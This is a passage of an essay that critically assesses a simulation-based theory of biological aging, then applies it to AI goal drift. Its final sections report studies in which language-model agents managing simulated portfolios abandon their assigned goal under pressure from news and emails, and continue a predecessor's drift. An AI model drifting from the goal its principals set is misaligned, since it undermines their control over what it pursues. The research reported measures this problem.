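Pio-Lopez and colleagues take the repairs as evidence that the tissue keeps dormant information about its lost organs, which the right signal can retrieve. But the procedure suggests that much of the information came from outside the tissue. The researchers found the wrong cells by comparing the tissue with the target face, which no cell can do. They then gave each of those cells its own evolved initial state, which comes from the genome and helps encode the layout of the face. The outside source is an inference from the methods, because the paper does not measure how much information the tissue contributed.

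Storage was high at the positions of the eyes, but resetting a wrong cell there overwrites all four of its numbers and clears its private memory. Nothing the cell stored about the eye before the reset can have helped to rebuild it, so any useful memory must have been in the cells that the researchers did not reset.

Resetting only the wrong cells worked better, which suggests that the other cells contribute something, but those include the organ's own surviving cells. The researchers intervened as soon as an organ fell below 60 percent, when more than half of its cells would usually still have been right. They were mostly repairing damaged organs, which is a weaker test of memory than regrowing an organ that has disappeared. Pio-Lopez and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as a demonstration that the tissue remembers "fully degraded features".

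A stricter test would be to wait until both eyes had gone and then reset the same cells in two kinds of tissue, one that once had eyes and one that never did. If eyes formed equally well in both, the repair would not depend on memory. The researchers could also give all the reset cells the same starting state, so that the layout of the eye would have to come from the tissue. They suggest something similar, that a general "primordial" state might be enough to restart development, but their experiments used each cell's own initial state.

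Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin prefer initial states to finished ones because it should be easier to return cells to one of a few early states than to supply the exact specialized type, out of many, that each location needs. In the simulation, however, giving the wrong cells their finished states worked about as well. Those cells did not have to develop again, which weakens the case that the repairs depend on restarting development.

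Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe their intervention as "hacking" by an external agent. More broadly, they think the developmental program lies dormant in the adult tissue and that a local reset can restart it. They write that regeneration is "learned for free", because evolution never selected the tissue for repair. "Dormant" is slightly misleading, because every cell runs the same network throughout its life. But the repairs show that this network can maintain an organ late in the run, without further evolution, once someone returns the organ's cells to suitable states.

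## What carries over to living animals and to artificial agents

A simulation can show that a mechanism of aging is plausible, but not that it operates in animals. Pio-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their simulated cells lack the molecular, genetic and signaling complexity of real ones and that the simulated tissue is tiny compared with an organ. They also offer two predictions that biologists can check against existing data.

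### Growth, regeneration and cancer

Species that keep growing or regenerating throughout life should age very little, because their cells always have an anatomical goal. Pio-Lopez and colleagues' examples include lobsters, certain sharks, planarian flatworms, and some trees and fungi. They also mention salamanders, which regrow lost limbs. Researchers have been unable to define an epigenetic clock, which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA, for salamanders over four years old.

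The same species should also get less cancer, because cells that share a goal are less likely to pursue their own. This prediction is the more surprising one, since lifelong growth gives dividing cells more chances to mutate, which by itself should raise the risk of cancer. But a long-lived species may also have evolved better defenses against mutation, so a low cancer rate would not show that a shared goal protects it.

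There is good evidence for such defenses. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* (Nussey, d'Adda di Fagagna and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans of 3 to more than 40 years. The longer-lived species were much better at repairing breaks through both strands of DNA. The Greenland shark, the longest-lived vertebrate, shows signs of natural selection on its DNA repair genes. It may therefore live long because it repairs its DNA well, whether or not it keeps growing. Nussey and colleagues conclude that no single process can explain why aging varies so much between species.

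Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why more animals don't grow throughout their lives, if growth prevents aging: continuous growth takes energy that animals need to reproduce and survive, and limited lifespans may help populations adapt. The first reason resembles the disposable soma theory, a standard evolutionary account in which animals put limited resources into reproduction at the expense of upkeep. But if upkeep simply takes too many resources, that could explain why bodies decline even if completing a goal has no effect.

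### Flatworms that regenerate but still age

Planarians offer a sharper test because a small fragment can regrow into a whole worm. In *Regeneration leads to global tissue rejuvenation in aging sexual planarians*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a sexually reproducing lineage of *Schmidtea mediterranea*. Each worm in this lineage starts as a fertilized egg, so the team could count its age from fertilization. Age is hard to determine in other planarians, which reproduce by splitting.

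The worms did age. The team checked 761 animals for extra eyes or misplaced eye pigment and found these defects in none at one month, 4 percent at three months, and 64 percent at 40 months. Older worms also lost neurons and muscle, became less fertile, moved less, and had more oxidative stress from reactive forms of oxygen. The team then cut old worms, let them regenerate, and measured them again.

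| Measure | Young worms | Old worms | Old worms after regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg capsules that hatched | 59% (4–7 months) | About 6% (12–24 months) | 58% (cut at 18–24 months) |
| Distance moved in 24 hours | About 6 meters more than old worms (5 months) | Baseline (17 months) | About 4 meters more than old worms (cut at 28 months) |
| Oxidative stress | Low (6 months) | High (16 months) | Similar to young worms (first cut at 12 months, tested at 24) |

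In another experiment, Dai and colleagues ruled out genetic differences by using clones of a single worm. They left 91 clones uncut for 30 months, and 14 of them, or 15 percent, developed abnormal eyes. Over the same period, they put another 90 clones through three rounds of cutting and regrowth, which multiplied them to about 2,000. None of the 217 worms they sampled from this group had abnormal eyes.

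These results support the idea that regeneration can rejuvenate an old body. Tissues far from the wound improved, and removing only the head was enough to restore fertility. But the worms aged even though they could regenerate all along, and their aging reversed only after an injury triggered regeneration. Their stem cells changed very little with age, so a lost ability to regenerate evidently did not cause their decline.

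The timing also fits poorly with the prediction about growth. The worms kept growing until they were about ten months old, but a few already had abnormal eyes at three months. In one inbred line, the share of egg capsules that hatched fell continuously from about 40 percent at day 200, when the worms were less than seven months old, to about 10 percent at day 600.

In their 2026 chapter *Multi-Scale Longevity*, Pio-Lopez and Levin make the narrower claim that asexual planarians show no evidence of aging as whole animals. They suggest that these worms stay young because they frequently split and regenerate. This explanation fits the results of Dai and colleagues, whom they cite in support of reactivating regeneration, but it changes the prediction, because an animal would need to rebuild itself regularly and not just be able to. Researchers could test this by preventing asexual worms from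 splitting and seeing whether they age.

Something similar may happen in mammals. *Regenerate to "Rejuvenate"* (Murach, Dungan and colleagues, 2025), which several of the planarian researchers co-wrote, describes an experiment in which researchers injured the muscles of 24-month-old mice with a chemical and let the muscles regrow for 35 days. The muscles' estimated age then fell by as much as 68 percent, depending on which epigenetic clock was used. Regrowth did not lower the estimated age of muscle in young mice. A lower estimate does not necessarily mean that a muscle works better, and Murach and colleagues call for studies of whether function also improves.

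The evidence from the worms and mice can't settle the dispute over what causes aging. Regeneration restarts the building of anatomy, which Pio-Lopez and colleagues think an old body needs, but it also replaces old cells with new ones, so a supporter of damage-based theories would expect it to help too.

### Evidence that could separate the theories

In *Atavistic Genetic Expression Dissociation (AGED) During Aging*, Pio-Lopez and Levin looked for signs of a breakdown in coordination among human cells. They sorted 19,660 human genes into 19 categories by how long ago each gene evolved, from genes that all living things share to genes that only primates have. They then examined which genes change activity with age. In two large datasets covering many tissues, these genes were older than average by 1.63 and 1.73 categories. In brain cells and mesenchymal stem cells, however, the most ancient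 genes were not overrepresented among those that changed.

They interpret the overall pattern as a partial return to the behavior of single-celled ancestors. But cells reverting to an ancestral state would presumably use their ancient genes more, and the data do not show this consistently. In one of the two collections, the most ancient genes that changed were about equally likely to become more or less active, and in the other, most became less active. Ancient genes also tend to control basic functions, which accumulated damage could disturb without any reversion. The study is compatible with the hypothesis but is not a strong test of it, because it does not measure whether cells still follow an anatomical setpoint.

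In *Multi-Scale Longevity*, Pio-Lopez and Levin call the loss of goal-directedness "one possible theory of aging". As in their 2024 review, they allow that either the setpoint degrades or cells stop acting on it. Treatment might need only a stimulus to revive an intact setpoint, but it would have to supply new information if the setpoint had degraded. They speculate that exercise prolongs life by mildly challenging the body's structure, which triggers repair. In *Theories of Aging*, posted in August 2026, Pio-Lopez, Jawanda and Levin write that aging "can occur in the absence of damage". This is weaker than the 2025 paper's claim that a body without a goal will start to degrade.

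In *Multi-Scale Longevity*, Pio-Lopez and Levin also write that feed-forward models, which they liken to cellular automata, do not fit a large part of biology. This argument fits poorly with their main evidence for aging without damage, which comes from a simulation using a neural cellular automaton. They could reply that the automaton's cells evolved to correct errors, though no cell compares the tissue with a stored target.

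Fight Aging!'s *Theorizing on Aging as Lack of Prioritization on Maintenance*, a commentary on the preprint, objects that theorizing about aging is far easier than developing technologies to repair aged tissue. It argues that only animal studies of such technologies can show which mechanisms matter. This is a fair challenge, and the studies could favor either side. If researchers repaired the known forms of damage in old animals and the animals still declined at the usual rate, that would support the hypothesis. Researchers could also try restoring a youthful anatomical signal, such as a voltage pattern, without repairing the damage. If organs recovered, it would be harder to argue that damage was the root cause of their decline.

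### Whether AI systems age

Pio-Lopez and colleagues devote only a few sentences of their 2025 paper to artificial intelligence. They suggest that any system that has reached its goal may age, in a broad sense, by slowly deviating from that goal. They write that declines in the performance of ChatGPT and other language models "could be interpreted as aging or developmental defects". They also argue that reaching a goal is completely different from maintaining it, and that engineers who want robust, autonomous AI should therefore train systems to do both.

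Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin cite a 2024 article by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in the *Harvard Data Science Review* as evidence that ChatGPT declined. The article compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had changed the models between the two dates, so the differences do not show that a fixed system deteriorates with time or use. The simulated tissue, by contrast, declined while its network stayed the same.

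Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal argue that the more times developers modify an AI system, the more likely it is to become misaligned. They compare the effect of random drift to that of a tiny added incentive for misalignment during training. The closest parallel in the aging paper is the experiment that randomly altered the network's weights at every step, in which most tissues kept their faces.

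### Three ways to lose a goal

"Loss of goal-directedness" can refer to at least three different failures. A system's training may never have covered the later period, so its behavior then is largely due to chance. A system's stored copy of its goal may degrade. Or a system's parts may start to pursue their own goals, as cells do in Levin's account of cancer.

The simulation clearly illustrates the gap in training, because selection acted only on the first 35 steps. It may also show a stored goal degrading, if the cells' noisy record of the face's layout counts as a stored goal. It does not show parts pursuing goals of their own, because an eye cell that becomes a face cell gains nothing at the tissue's expense. In some runs with altered weights, one cell type spread through the tissue, which Pio-Lopez and colleagues liken to cancer. But all the cells in those runs still shared one network,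 so none followed different rules from the rest.

These failures would call for different remedies in an AI system. Developers could fill a gap in training with longer tasks, and they could protect a stored goal by repeating or safeguarding the instructions. Neither remedy would necessarily help a team of AI agents pursuing conflicting goals.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured a related problem called goal drift, a change over time in what an agent pursues. An agent that gets worse at arithmetic while still trying to answer correctly has not drifted, because its goal is the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies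 it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent toward the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

The team compared each agent's investments with those it made without such pressure:

drift = share of budget invested according to the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

For example, if an agent invests 80 percent of its budget in line with its goal without pressure but only 60 percent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The team counted negative results as zero. When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimize emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced drift significantly. In the hardest setting, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

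Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the portfolio at each step, so an agent could return to zero drift by correcting its mistakes. Over 30 steps under pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift. The team then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Several of the newer models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The takeover test used a single drifted history, so other histories might give different results. The effect also varied when the team moved the test to a simulated emergency room.

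A language model agent resembles the simulated tissue in one important respect, which is that its network stays fixed while the information it acts on changes and comes to include earlier errors. A simulated cell responds to its neighbors even when they are the wrong type, just as a language model responds to the earlier decisions in its record even when they were bad. Arike and colleagues found that agents drifted more from their goals as they became more prone to continue the patterns in a growing record.

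The analogy fails in other respects. The agents in the main tests had not finished their task, since a fund manager can always seek more profit. Outside pressure made them drift toward a specific competing goal, whereas the tissue lost its structure without any pressure toward a different one. An agent's instructions may also lose influence, but their text stays intact in its record, while the layout of a simulated face can degrade.

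Both teams also tested agents that completed a temporary goal and then had to switch to their main one. Arike and colleagues found that longer temporary phases led to more drift. When Menon and colleagues had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after such a switch, most identified the main goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks left from the earlier phase. The agents were still partly acting on the old goal rather than becoming aimless after reaching it. This more closely resembles the hyperfunction theory, in which processes suited to growth continue after growth has ended.

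A direct test would give an agent a task it can finish, leave it running without pressure or new instructions, and track what it does. Neither study did this. No other research group appears to have applied the aging model to AI, so the case for applying it rests on brief remarks by Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) compare cells and AI systems more broadly, describing both as working toward goals by repeatedly reducing errors. That comparison could justify looking for shared failures, but it is not evidence that AI systems age.

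The advice to train for upkeep has better support than the claim that AI systems age. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues had already trained neural cellular automata to produce patterns that persist. For language-model agents, the results of Menon and colleagues suggest starting training runs from records that already contain mistakes and rewarding the agent for returning to its assigned goal.
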